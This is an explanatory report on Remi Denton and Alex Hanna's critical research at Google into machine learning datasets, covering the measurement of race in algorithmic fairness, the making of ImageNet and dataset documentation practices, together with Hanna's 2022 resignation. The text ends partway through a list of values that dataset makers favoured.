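# Critical dataset research by Emily (now Remi) Denton and Alex Hanna at Google, and Hanna's 2022 departure

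## The researchers, their team at Google and the questions they asked

Between 2019 and 2021 two researchers at Google, the computer scientist Remi Denton and the sociologist Alex Hanna, wrote a series of papers on who makes the data used in machine learning, how that data sorts people into categories, and how some datasets became standards for a whole field. Two of these papers were the basis for the rest. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) criticized the treatment of race in algorithmic fairness, the research field that defines, measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment by automated systems. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposed a programme of research into where datasets come from. In February 2022 Hanna resigned from Google with a public essay calling the company a "racialized organization",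 a sociological term for an organization whose structure distributes resources and standing along racial lines.

This report covers Hanna's resignation alongside the papers because both draw on the same sociology. The 2019 paper described race as a property of "institutions, organizations, and larger structures", and in 2022 Hanna applied that idea to Google. A reader can still accept the argument about datasets and doubt her account of Google, or the reverse, because neither proves the other.

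The papers appeared under the name Emily Denton. Denton has stayed at Google, and their Google Research staff page, *Remi Denton*, lists their work up to 2026.

### The authors and the Ethical AI team

Denton came to dataset research from machine learning. According to a biography from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), they earned a doctorate at New York University's Courant Institute, where they worked on generative models of images and video, which produce new pictures resembling those in their training data. Denton (2016) presented one such method in *Symposium*, a talk on Microsoft's website. The method builds an image in stages, from coarse to fine.

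Hanna studied computer science, mathematics and sociology at Purdue University and then took a doctorate in sociology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to *Alex Hanna*, published by DAIR, the research institute she joined after Google. For her dissertation she built software that uses machine learning to find and classify reports of protests, which gave her experience of making a dataset before she began to criticize existing ones. She taught for two years at the University of Toronto, moved to Google to write teaching material on machine learning, and then joined its Ethical AI team. Most of the later research is an attempt to recover the decisions that go into making datasets. In an interview reposted in Hunter College's *End of Semester Inspiration*, Hanna said that datasets reach engineers "neatly packaged in a downloadable file", although each is the product of "hundreds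 if not thousands of decisions".

Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, when two colleagues asked Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had come from Microsoft the year before, to become their manager. Timnit Gebru, well known for her work on errors in facial analysis, joined as co-leader in September 2018. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) put the team at about a dozen people and described it as more diverse than the rest of the company in gender, race and academic background. He also reported that Mitchell and Gebru had to lobby executives before they could hire sociologists and anthropologists alongside the usual computer science PhDs.

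Mitchell described those hires to VentureBeat in October 2020. She said the team had brought in three social scientists, which she called "a bit of an intervention". They were to study critical race theory, a body of legal and social scholarship that treats racism as built into institutions and not only as individual prejudice, and "literally make this part of our development process". VentureBeat's example of this work was the 2019 paper on race, which is research, not a product. The team did change some products. Simonite reports that one member's quiet chat with an engineer helped remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies, but this was a familiar kind of fix that didn't require critical race theory. The social scientists' influence is easy to document in the team's research but much harder to find in Google's products.

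Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud, both at Google, co-wrote the 2019 paper with Denton and Hanna. Smart also worked on the 2020 paper, as did Hilary Nicole and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who listed Google Research as their affiliation, and Razvan Amironesei, a research fellow at the University of San Francisco. Google dismissed the team's two leaders, Gebru in December 2020 (the company maintains that she resigned) and Mitchell in February 2021, before the last papers in the series came out.

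### One photograph and its label

A photograph of a cat is of little use to a system that must learn to tell cats from dogs until someone labels it "cat". This human labeling work is called annotation, and a dataset is a collection of labeled examples, often thousands or millions. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers until it produces "cat" for this photograph and most others like it, without an engineer writing rules about ears or whiskers. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) used a cat detector like this in *Lines of Sight*, a magazine essay for general readers, to explain why the choice of pictures matters.

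Engineers then test the system on photographs that were not used in training and count the right answers. Suppose it labels 95 out of 100 correctly. If every cat in the test was indoors, the score does not measure how well it labels cats in gardens, and the system may fail on most of them.

Large datasets need more labels than a laboratory can produce, so researchers pay crowdworkers, people who do small tasks for small sums through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the photograph on the sofa, the task may be to answer yes or no to whether it shows a cat. Most people would agree on the answer. They agree much less when the picture shows a person and the label is a race, even though the procedure and the data format can be exactly the same.

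A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare their systems. The best known in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of about fourteen million labelled pictures from the web. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to government funders who, after the slump in AI research in the 1980s, wanted a more accurate measure of what their grants had achieved. Benchmarks let a laboratory with little money use data that only a rich one could afford to collect and annotate, and a single agreed score lets a field judge new work without waiting for slower methods such as peer review. But researchers who need a record result to publish have a reason to choose whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps with the problem the benchmark is supposed to represent.

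### What fairness research was asking by 2019

Algorithmic fairness was then a young field that had grown around an annual workshop begun in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of the workshop's founders, told Simonite that colleagues at first "thought it was silly to work on this". Two years later the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school. Most speakers looked for a mathematical definition of fairness that a programmer could write into code, such as requiring a system to make errors at the same rate for every group. Such definitions multiplied, and VentureBeat reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan counted 21 ways of measuring fairness. In the same article, Hanna complained that the field discussed fairness as "a kind of metric that can be solved" when it should have been inquiring into justice.

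Criticism of datasets in those years mostly concerned who was missing from them. The standard example was Gender Shades, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services made almost no errors on white men but many on Black women. The likely cause was that companies had trained them on photographs from the web that included too many men and too many white and Western people. If so, the obvious fix is to collect more pictures of the people who are missing.

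Denton and colleagues granted that equal representation in training data plays "a non-trivial role" in meeting the technical definitions of fairness, but they objected that it had crowded out other questions. Collecting more data can also do harm. In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna and colleagues cite IBM, which tried to make a set of faces more diverse by taking millions of photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them. They add that if more data is always the answer, only companies that already hold enormous amounts of data and computing capacity can make a system fair.

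These are good reasons to ask how a dataset came about, but they don't refute the older criticism. When a category is reasonably clear but its examples are lopsided, counting who is missing identifies a fault that someone can fix and retest. The objection is strongest when the category itself is doubtful, because adding pictures to a badly defined category only produces more examples of the same mistake.

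### Datasets as infrastructure

*Bringing the People Back In* is a short paper written for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2020, and it reports no new data. Its main claim is that benchmark datasets work as infrastructure. Like water pipes, they are a shared background that other work depends on and that goes unnoticed while it functions. The paper stresses that what goes unnoticed depends on where one stands. An engineer who downloads a finished dataset may never think about annotation, which was the whole job of the crowdworker who looked at the pictures one by one.

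Denton and colleagues gave four reasons for the comparison. A model learns only the distinctions in its training data, so one trained only on the labels "cat" and "dog" will classify a fox as one or the other. Benchmarks also define progress, and a subfield can come to equate a better score with a better understanding of its problem. Over time, a popular dataset may become a convenient stand-in for a more complicated world, like the fruit fly in genetics, which biologists study partly because it is cheap and easy to handle. Finally, research datasets influence commercial products because researchers carry their habits between universities and companies.

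These four points are not equally well supported. The first follows from how this type of machine learning works. The last would need evidence from inside companies, whose own data are mostly private and far larger than anything in public use. The paper instead argues that researchers treat company data as larger than research data but rarely as different in kind. That is plausible, but nobody could confirm it from published research datasets alone.

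Some evidence also counts against a strong reading of the claim that users stop noticing infrastructure. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers created Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures, because they had come to see MNIST, an older benchmark, as overused and too easy. Others have questioned whether ImageNet still measures progress. So researchers do sometimes inspect their infrastructure. But they inspected MNIST because it had become too easy to be informative, and a researcher can notice that without asking who chose the categories or what the annotators earned.

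To make such choices visible again, the researchers used genealogy, the philosopher Michel Foucault's method of tracing how, and through what relations of power, a practice came to seem natural. They wanted people to be able to contest datasets, which is easier when it is clear that someone chose the categories and could have chosen differently. They also wanted social scientists to shift their attention from the people datasets describe to the people who make them.

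### The four questions

The programme's first question is how dataset makers describe and justify their decisions. Denton and colleagues planned to read datasets and their accompanying papers as texts, looking for a fixed list of things while also noting themes that emerged from the reading. In July 2020 they were already doing this for computer vision. Scheuerman led the study of this question, published in 2021.

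They next asked how particular benchmarks were created, and in what circumstances. They compared benchmarks to the HeLa cells used in medical research, which a white biologist took without consent from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, before her death in 1951. To answer the question, they planned to study a handful of datasets in depth and interview their creators and others who had worked on them. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021) addressed the question for ImageNet using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for the assumptions and power relations they carry. This was a narrower method than the one planned.

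The authors also asked how a benchmark becomes authoritative and how its authority affects research. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they argued that a good result does not spread by itself, because scientists have to answer sceptics and win allies. They planned to analyse citations and the networks between institutions. Koch and colleagues, a group made up of Denton, Hanna and two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up the quantitative part of this work, examining which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020 and which institutions had introduced them.

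The remaining question was what people do day to day, and what they take for granted, when they collect, sort and label data. The negotiations that shape a dataset seldom leave a written record, so the authors proposed an ethnography, with observers in computer science laboratories around hubs such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. None of the three studies from 2021 was an ethnography, and the series left this question open. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), which Hanna co-authored, surveyed existing concerns about datasets and did not involve laboratory observation either.

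### Four kinds of evidence

The papers and the essay use four kinds of evidence, which need to be judged differently. The argument about race in fairness research is conceptual, so it depends on whether its distinctions hold and whether researchers who ignore them make mistakes that matter. The studies of dataset papers and of ImageNet rely on documents, which can show what the makers thought worth writing down, and sometimes what they left out, but not how they worked day to day. Counting across datasets can show how widespread a pattern is, but reveals little about anyone's reasons. Hanna's resignation essay is testimony. It is the closest of these works to an observer's report from inside an AI laboratory, though Hanna was involved in the events and wrote about how the company treated people, not how images were labelled.

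## Race as a measured category in fairness research

An auditor needs data on each person's race to check whether a system treats racial groups equally. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, which Hanna and colleagues posted in December 2019, examines who records that data, on what basis, and what goes wrong when researchers treat it as a simple fact about a person. They presented the paper in January 2020 at FAT*, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness now called FAccT.

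They start from the view, common in the social sciences, that race is socially constructed. People drew up racial categories in particular places for particular purposes, and could have drawn them differently. The categories still have real effects. A label that once helped justify slavery can still influence where someone lives and how the police treat them. They argue that fairness methods use the label but ignore this background, because datasets record race as a fixed attribute with a handful of possible values.

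Missing context matters most when someone uses the data to explain a difference. Suppose that patients labelled Black recover more slowly, and the dataset has no information on their housing or on how hospitals treated them. An analyst may attribute the difference to race itself and look for a remedy in the patients rather than in their housing or care. Public health researchers have increasingly turned from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism, and Hanna and colleagues want fairness researchers to do the same. One of their examples is a survey of predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from police records. The problem there can be seen without breaking the forecasts down by race. Rashida Richardson and her co-authors found that in nine of 13 US jurisdictions, the software took in data from periods when the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt,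 racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

Recording race can expose the causes of inequality as well as hide them. Hanna, Denton and their co-authors accept that measuring race is important for finding out whether a system works worse for some groups. They object to race columns whose origin nobody has examined, and they found one in the best-known dispute in the field.

### The race column in the COMPAS data

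COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalysed the data and defended its product. Fairness researchers have used the case to test their definitions of fairness ever since.

COMPAS did not take race as an input. ProPublica's race labels came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which sorted defendants into Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and, in 343 cases, "Other". In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), the computational social scientist Sebastian Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes complained that people debating COMPAS had examined the algorithm for bias but largely ignored how the sheriff's office produced its racial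 statistics.

Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica authors, told Hanna and colleagues in August 2019 that he did not know how the county had classified people by race. Police forces have no common method for recording race. An officer may ask the person, copy a state record or judge by appearance. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that the race recorded for one person can change between records in the same jurisdiction.

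None of this overturns ProPublica's finding, but it leaves open whether the finding describes people who consider themselves Black or people whom officers took to be Black. The second group may even be the better one for a question about policing, but ProPublica used it because that was the column that came with the data.

### Where the categories came from

Broward County's list closely resembles the federal government's, which has changed many times. Benthall and Haynes recount that the 1890 census used the category "quadroon" for people with "one-fourth black blood". By 1930 the census followed the "one drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person "Negro". Until 1960 interviewers decided what to record under "race". The Census Bureau then kept the label but began asking people to identify their own race, a change that the sociologist Matthew Snipp called a "fundamental redefinition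 of race".

In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, issued Directive No. 15, which established five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. Companies and schools also adopted these groups. A 1997 revision gave Pacific Islanders their own category, made Hispanic an ethnicity rather than a race, and let people choose more than one race. Broward County's list, which counts Hispanic as a race and has no Pacific Islander category, is closer to the 1977 version.

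The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 standards. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), agencies must now ask about race and ethnicity in one combined question, add a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and collect more detailed answers. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, gives estimates of that group's U.S. population in 2024 from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry, race or other characteristics.

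The 2024 standards are formally in effect, but their future is doubtful. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed them in September 2025 but moved the compliance deadline to September 2029. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. The Census Bureau had planned to add the combined question to its American Community Survey in 2027, but The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) reports that a notice that month left the change out without explanation. In September 2026, the administration proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity at all, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

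### Different measures of race

Operationalization is social scientists' term for turning an abstract concept such as race into something they can record and measure. The sociologist Wendy Roth distinguishes several ways to operationalize race, and Hanna and colleagues adapted her table of them for fairness researchers. The version here is shorter.

| Dimension | What it records | Usual measurement | Outcomes it suits |
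|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person sees their own race, without preset options | Open question | Voting, political mobilization, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Closed question | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, by appearance | The race others assign on sight | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
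| Observed race, by interaction | The race others assign from accent, language or surname | Interviewer's judgement after a conversation | Discrimination in work and housing |
| Reflected race | The race a person believes others assign to them | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Physical features such as skin colour and hair texture | Interviewer's rating or a physical scale | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |

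These measures can conflict for the same person. Roth cites health studies in which people's own answers differed from their medical records, interviewers' judgements or death certificates.

Such disagreements can change an audit's results, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 200 defendants who did not reoffend, 100 classify themselves as Black and 100 as white. A program wrongly flagged 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants as high-risk, so the error rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose the police recorded 20 of the self-classified white defendants as Black, and the program had flagged 12 of those 20. Using the police labels, the error rates are 35% (42 of 120) for Black defendants and 10% (8 of 80) for white defendants, a gap of 25 points.

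The program made the same 50 mistakes in both calculations. The result depends on who the 20 are. If the program had flagged only two of them, the police labels would have shrunk the gap to about four points. An auditor with only one of the two columns can't tell whether the other would widen or narrow the gap.

The paper cites evidence from sociology but contains no example with real data from a machine learning system. Howell and Emerson compared five ways of recording race by how well each predicted inequality in the United States. The results differed for each measure, and self-identified race in five categories explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives. This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters. It offers less support for the complaint that researchers' usual categories are too simple, because the most successful measure was a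 self-report with five options.

Saperstein and Penner reported that a person's recorded race can change with their circumstances. People whose income rose were more likely to "lighten" themselves in later survey answers, and people who lost a job or went to prison were more likely to "darken". If so, race in a criminal record may partly result from contact with the police, and a researcher who treats it as a fixed starting point has the order of events wrong. Benthall and Haynes note that critics have attributed the finding to measurement error, although a study found that Hungarians of mixed descent were similarly more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship. Hanna and colleagues cite Saperstein and Penner without mentioning the criticism.

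### Group fairness and interchangeable groups

The race column then goes into a formula. Group fairness is a family of definitions that require some statistic to be equal across groups. Write A for a person's group, Y for what actually happened (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the program's prediction. Three common definitions are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for every group. The program flags the same share of Black and white defendants, whatever they go on to do.
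- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) is the same for every group, both when Y = 0 and when Y = 1. Among people who did not reoffend, the program wrongly flags equal shares of each group, and among people who did, it misses equal shares.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S, A) is the same for every group at each risk score S. If 60% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so do 60% of white defendants with that score.

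All three formulas are symmetrical. Swapping the labels "Black" and "white" does not change what they require, and they would apply in the same way to two groups with no history of inequality between them. Hanna and colleagues object that this treats the groups as interchangeable and ignores the hierarchy that is the reason for comparing them. Drawing on Black feminist writers and the philosophers Charles Mills and Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that equal treatment by an algorithm is an incomplete remedy for people who have already been treated unequally elsewhere.

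The objection is strongest when engineers use a formula as a target. In the invented example, a program could close the original 10-point gap by wrongly flagging ten more white people, which would equalize the false alarm rates without helping any Black defendant. The objection is weaker when researchers use the same statistics to describe a system, because a symmetrical measure can still reveal a very unequal result, as ProPublica's did. The authors are therefore more favorable to what they call disaggregated analysis, which reports a system's performance separately for each group without declaring it fair or unfair.

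"Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness" praises the Gender Shades study for evaluating facial analysis systems by skin type, which suits systems whose only input is images. It also warns against treating skin type as race, or measuring faces in ever more detail. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset included labels for facial dimensions and proportions, and such measurements have a history in phrenology and eugenics.

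### Four recommendations and no procedure

Hanna and colleagues recommend that fairness researchers treat race as having several dimensions, take care in defining and measuring it, study the social processes that produce racial inequality, and consider the perspectives of the people a system affects most. The second recommendation is the most practical. Researchers should say which categories they used, who assigned people to them and why, and should collect more than one measure where they can.

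The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how many published fairness results would change under a different measure of race, or by how much. It also gives no procedure for choosing a measure. Roth's table narrows the options, but it lists criminal justice under both observed race and phenotype, so an auditor of COMPAS could defend either. The recommendation to start from the perspectives of marginalized groups also leaves the choice open, since members of a group may disagree about which harm is worst. The paper does establish the more modest point that a gap between racial groups can't be interpreted without knowing how people were assigned to those groups.

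### Learning categories from segregation

Benthall and Haynes argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial labels helps entrench categories that are unequal by origin. They proposed a more radical solution, in which an algorithm would look for groups that society has separated, without using data on anyone's race.

The method begins with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person that bear on physical appearance, social class and national origin. An analyst adds these up for each neighbourhood, then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of facts on which neighbourhoods differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides people into two "race-like" groups, which an engineer can use in a fairness formula in place of race. A second version uses pairs of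 people who know each other instead of neighbourhoods. Benthall and Haynes did not build or test either version.

Hanna and colleagues agreed with their diagnosis but rejected their proposed solution for three reasons. First, race exists as a way people sort one another, so replacing it with a substitute avoids the problem. Second, segregation is only one setting in which race matters, and groups derived from housing may make little sense in a study of courts, schools or hiring. Third, people will read race-like categories as race anyway, just as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results, despite geneticists' warnings.

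The first reply sets too high a standard, because a measure of segregation can be useful in some settings without replacing race in all of them. The second overlooks the version for social networks, which an analyst could apply to a school or a workplace. The third is the strongest. The proposal also has a further difficulty, only partly acknowledged in the paper. The suggested way to check whether the learned groups capture racial inequality is to compare them with people's racial labels, which the proposal was meant to avoid using.

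### What fairness researchers did with race

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, checked the complaint about careless categories against the field's own papers. Abdu read and coded 60 full-length papers on fairness that mentioned race, all from the FAccT conferences of 2018 to 2020. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. Only three of the 24 disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them in "other", and one left them out.

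Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of racial categories. Some authors used whatever categories came with the data. Others used two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. One team had no access to any sensitive attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset as a stand-in.

These counts support Hanna and colleagues' point about the lack of justification but complicate their explanation for it. They had stressed categories inherited from the state, but no paper in the sample used the exact census scheme. Abdu and colleagues conclude that computer scientists' own preferences, such as efficiency and methods that work for any group, mattered as much as legal categories. They also note that using different schemes isn't necessarily a fault, since different settings may call for different groups.

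The sample is best read as a baseline. It can't show whether the 2019 paper changed anyone's practice, because Hanna and her co-authors presented that paper at the last of the three conferences. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) still found little attention to justifying racial categories. This suggests slow uptake, but nobody has repeated the count for later years with the same method.

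### Missing data and federal policy

An auditor who has only one crude variable for race, or none, may reasonably object that advice to collect several measures is of little use. Collecting more demographic data also poses risks to individuals and whole communities, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe, and Benthall and Haynes warn that labels gathered to fight racism can still be used for racist purposes.

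Companies can instead infer race from other information. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues write that supporters hope inference will help companies find discrimination, while sceptics point to inaccurate guesses and doubtful categories. Inference can also enable discrimination. Facebook inferred users' "ethnic affinity" from their activity and offered it to advertisers, and ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to exclude groups from housing advertisements, which is illegal.

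Despite these difficulties, an auditor with a single column can still follow the paper's least demanding recommendation, which is to state where the column came from and which conclusions it can't support. But official data may become scarcer. Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. The commission argued that the reports were unnecessary for enforcing the law and might encourage discrimination. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), which proposes restricting demographic questions, calls race an example of "immaterial personal characteristics". Hanna and her co-authors also distrust racial categories, but they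 conclude that governments and researchers must keep measuring race because it still affects people's lives.

Critical race theory has become a political target. In September 2020 President Donald Trump barred federal agencies and contractors from training staff in what his order called "divisive concepts" about race and sex. President Joe Biden revoked that order in January 2021. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the language models that agencies buy. It calls for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lists critical race theory among the ideas it describes as threats to both. The order does not stop anyone from publishing research like the 2019 paper, but it may give companies that sell to the government a reason to avoid association with such work.

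## What documents and usage records show about ImageNet and other datasets

Someone chose each of ImageNet's approximately 20,000 categories, just as someone decided how the race column in a police database would sort people. In 2021 Hanna and colleagues published a history of ImageNet in the journal *Big Data & Society*, examining how its makers had justified their choices. Two other studies from the same year covered many datasets, which helps show whether ImageNet is typical.

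### The making of ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, got the idea for ImageNet from WordNet, a database from the 1980s that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, told her about an abandoned side project to find one picture of each concept. Li wanted a huge number of pictures instead, enough to "map out the entire world of objects". Senior colleagues told her this was too ambitious, and federal funders turned her down.

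Li's team typed WordNet nouns into image search engines and downloaded the results. Only about one result in ten showed what the noun named, so people had to check them. The team first hired undergraduates, until her collaborator Jia Deng worked out that they would need 19 years to finish. It then considered letting an algorithm do part of the sorting, but the labels would have been only as good as the algorithm. It turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 crowdworkers in 167 countries checked whether each picture matched its noun. The team kept a picture if enough workers confirmed it. ImageNet grew to over 14 million images. PASCAL VOC, the main dataset of this kind before it, had 19,737 images in 20 categories.

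From 2010 to 2017 the team ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, put the error rate of the leading programs at around 25% in 2011, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto cut it to 16% with a neural network, a program that learned all 60 million of its internal numbers through training. Their rivals still relied largely on hand-designed visual features. Neural networks were not new, but they needed far more labelled pictures than earlier datasets contained. The win helped make them, under the new name of deep learning, the dominant approach in AI.

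### Fifteen documents

Hanna and her co-authors applied critical discourse analysis to 15 sources. Ten came from ImageNet's makers or reported on them, including the 2009 paper that introduced the dataset, slides from 2010 and recordings of Li's talks. The other five were later works by other researchers, several of whom took ImageNet as a model.

Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology, and the artist Trevor Paglen had already examined ImageNet's categories for people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), they highlighted labels such as "Bad Person", "Drug Addict" and "Call Girl". They called their work an archaeology of datasets, in which they examined a finished collection to expose its assumptions. Hanna and colleagues built on this but considered it insufficient. In their genealogy, they ask how circumstances, such as a cheap crowdwork platform and the demands of funders and journals, made one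 way of building a dataset seem obvious. For example, an archaeology can show that ImageNet includes the label "debtor" and that it is unfair to the people pictured, but with a genealogy researchers can ask why anyone expected a stranger to confirm from a photograph that someone owed money.

### More data, obvious meanings and anonymous workers

The first finding is that collecting data became a goal in itself. Li's early research was about learning from a handful of examples, a focus she later attributed to the shortage of digital images at the time. After 2012, researchers in other fields tried to build their own "ImageNets". MusicNet has 330 classical recordings with over a million labels for the timing of notes, and ShapeNet has three-dimensional models arranged by WordNet's hierarchy. Researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University used JFT-300, an internal Google collection of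 300 million images, and were vague about where the images came from.

These examples show how widely people imitated ImageNet. They are weaker evidence that data had become an end in itself, because the JFT-300 researchers also reported record results on image classification and so had a practical reason to want more pictures.

Second, the makers treated the meaning of a picture as self-evident. They called the crowdworkers' task "verification" and wrote about the "accuracy" of search results, as if each picture had a correct label that workers only had to confirm. The task encouraged speed and gave no rules for interpretation. When workers disagreed, the majority decided. In a 2012 talk, Li described an experiment in which students saw a picture for a fraction of a second and could still say what was in it. She joked that the student whose answer she showed was "not special". Hanna and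 colleagues take her to mean that anyone would have seen the same thing.

A majority vote is a sensible way to catch careless answers when a question has a right answer, such as whether a photo shows a lobster, and the ImageNet team may have used the word "verification" only for convenience. But the team used the same procedure for categories such as "debtor" and "snob", where agreement among strangers may only show that they share a stereotype.

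Li called the workers who labelled the images a "Godsend", but ImageNet's makers did not disclose what they paid them, which countries most of them lived in, or anything else about who they were. On a slide from 2010, the makers asked whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners", next to a cartoon of a tired prisoner with a ball and chain. They answered with figures from Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University. Most of the workers he studied had full-time jobs and did these tasks for extra cash, and most earned under $100 a week. The figures suggest that most workers did not depend on the money, but they don't show what an hour of labelling paid.

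Hanna and colleagues included nothing written by annotators, partly because little such writing survives and partly because they chose texts that were influential among researchers. Their account of annotation work therefore comes from the people who commissioned it. It also reflects their own interpretation, and another reader might find more humour or less ideology in the same slides. They tested no models, so they could not show that any of these assumptions made a system less accurate or less fair.

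As Luccioni and Crawford recount, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) found that ImageNet's makers had told workers to ignore other objects in a picture, so many pictures with one label could correctly have had several. Beyer and colleagues (2020) relabelled the competition's test images more carefully and concluded that many reported gains came from quirks of the dataset rather than better methods. These findings support the suspicion that a picture often has no single correct label, at least for ordinary objects.

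### What the makers corrected

Hanna and her co-authors praised ImageNet's makers for documenting their work more openly than many others in the field. In 2019 Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, an app that applied ImageNet's labels for people to users' own photographs. Five days later the ImageNet team responded to the criticism by removing about half of the dataset's images of people.

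In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang, Li and colleagues reviewed all 2,832 of ImageNet's categories for people. They removed 1,593 as potentially offensive and another 1,081 as impossible to judge by eye, which left 158. People's faces were blurred in a later version of the competition images. About 17% of those images contained at least one face, although only three of the 1,000 categories were for people. Blurring the faces reduced accuracy very little.

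Luccioni and Crawford inspected the 158 remaining categories and found many problems. "Rapper" contained only pictures of Black men, and "legal representative" only men in business suits. "Friend" and "stranger" describe relationships that a photograph can't show. More than 25,000 images from deleted categories were still in the dataset under other labels. For instance, a picture from "lover" now appeared under "bosom".

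They also checked whether anyone was using the corrected version. Of 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on the full ImageNet, 20 dated from after the corrected version's release, but only one was trained on it. The official 2011 version, which ImageNet's own website no longer offered, was used for 24, and copies that Google or Microsoft had adapted for themselves were used for 38. Crawford was reviewing a response to her own earlier criticism, so her assessment of the repair isn't neutral, but the count of models doesn't depend on her view and anyone can check it. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, its makers can correct their own copy but not everyone else's. Nobody knows how many commercial systems were trained on the uncorrected version.

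### Whether the belief in scale was right

Hanna and colleagues called the belief that more data makes better systems an "ideological formation". The belief has largely proved correct as a prediction about performance. By 2026, models trained on far more text and images than ImageNet contains could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and do a day's programming without help. Faster chips and better training methods also contributed, and it is hard to say how much came from data alone. Still, ImageNet's success in 2012 gave researchers a good reason to collect more data.

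Nobody asked the people in ImageNet's photographs for permission to use their images, and the critics' objection to this holds however accurate the resulting systems are. If anything, the success of large datasets makes the problem bigger, because asking permission is much harder for hundreds of millions of pictures than for thousands. A model's score also doesn't measure how much its annotators were paid.

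It is less clear whose view the labels carry. Hanna and colleagues cite research showing that ImageNet associates bikinis with women, and trout with anglers showing off their catch. These associations reflect what people photographed in the 2000s and what search engines ranked highly. Pictures from other sources might weaken them, but someone would still have to choose those sources and decide how to label the pictures.

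### Other computer vision datasets

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna looked for similar practices across the field in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They listed about 500 computer vision datasets and sampled 114 publications, which described 113 datasets for a range of tasks. They coded each publication on 95 variables, including whether it reported annotators' pay or demographics, or an ethics review. They then reread the texts for recurring themes, an approach closer to that of the ImageNet study.

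They concluded that dataset makers favoured four values at the expense of four others:

- Efficiency over care. Makers wanted data quickly and cheaply, and gave less attention to the people who appeared in it or labelled it.
- Universality over context. They aimed at datasets for general use, with no particular application in mind.
- Impartiality over positionality. They presented labels as neutral and did not discuss how their own or their annotators' backgrounds might have influenced them.
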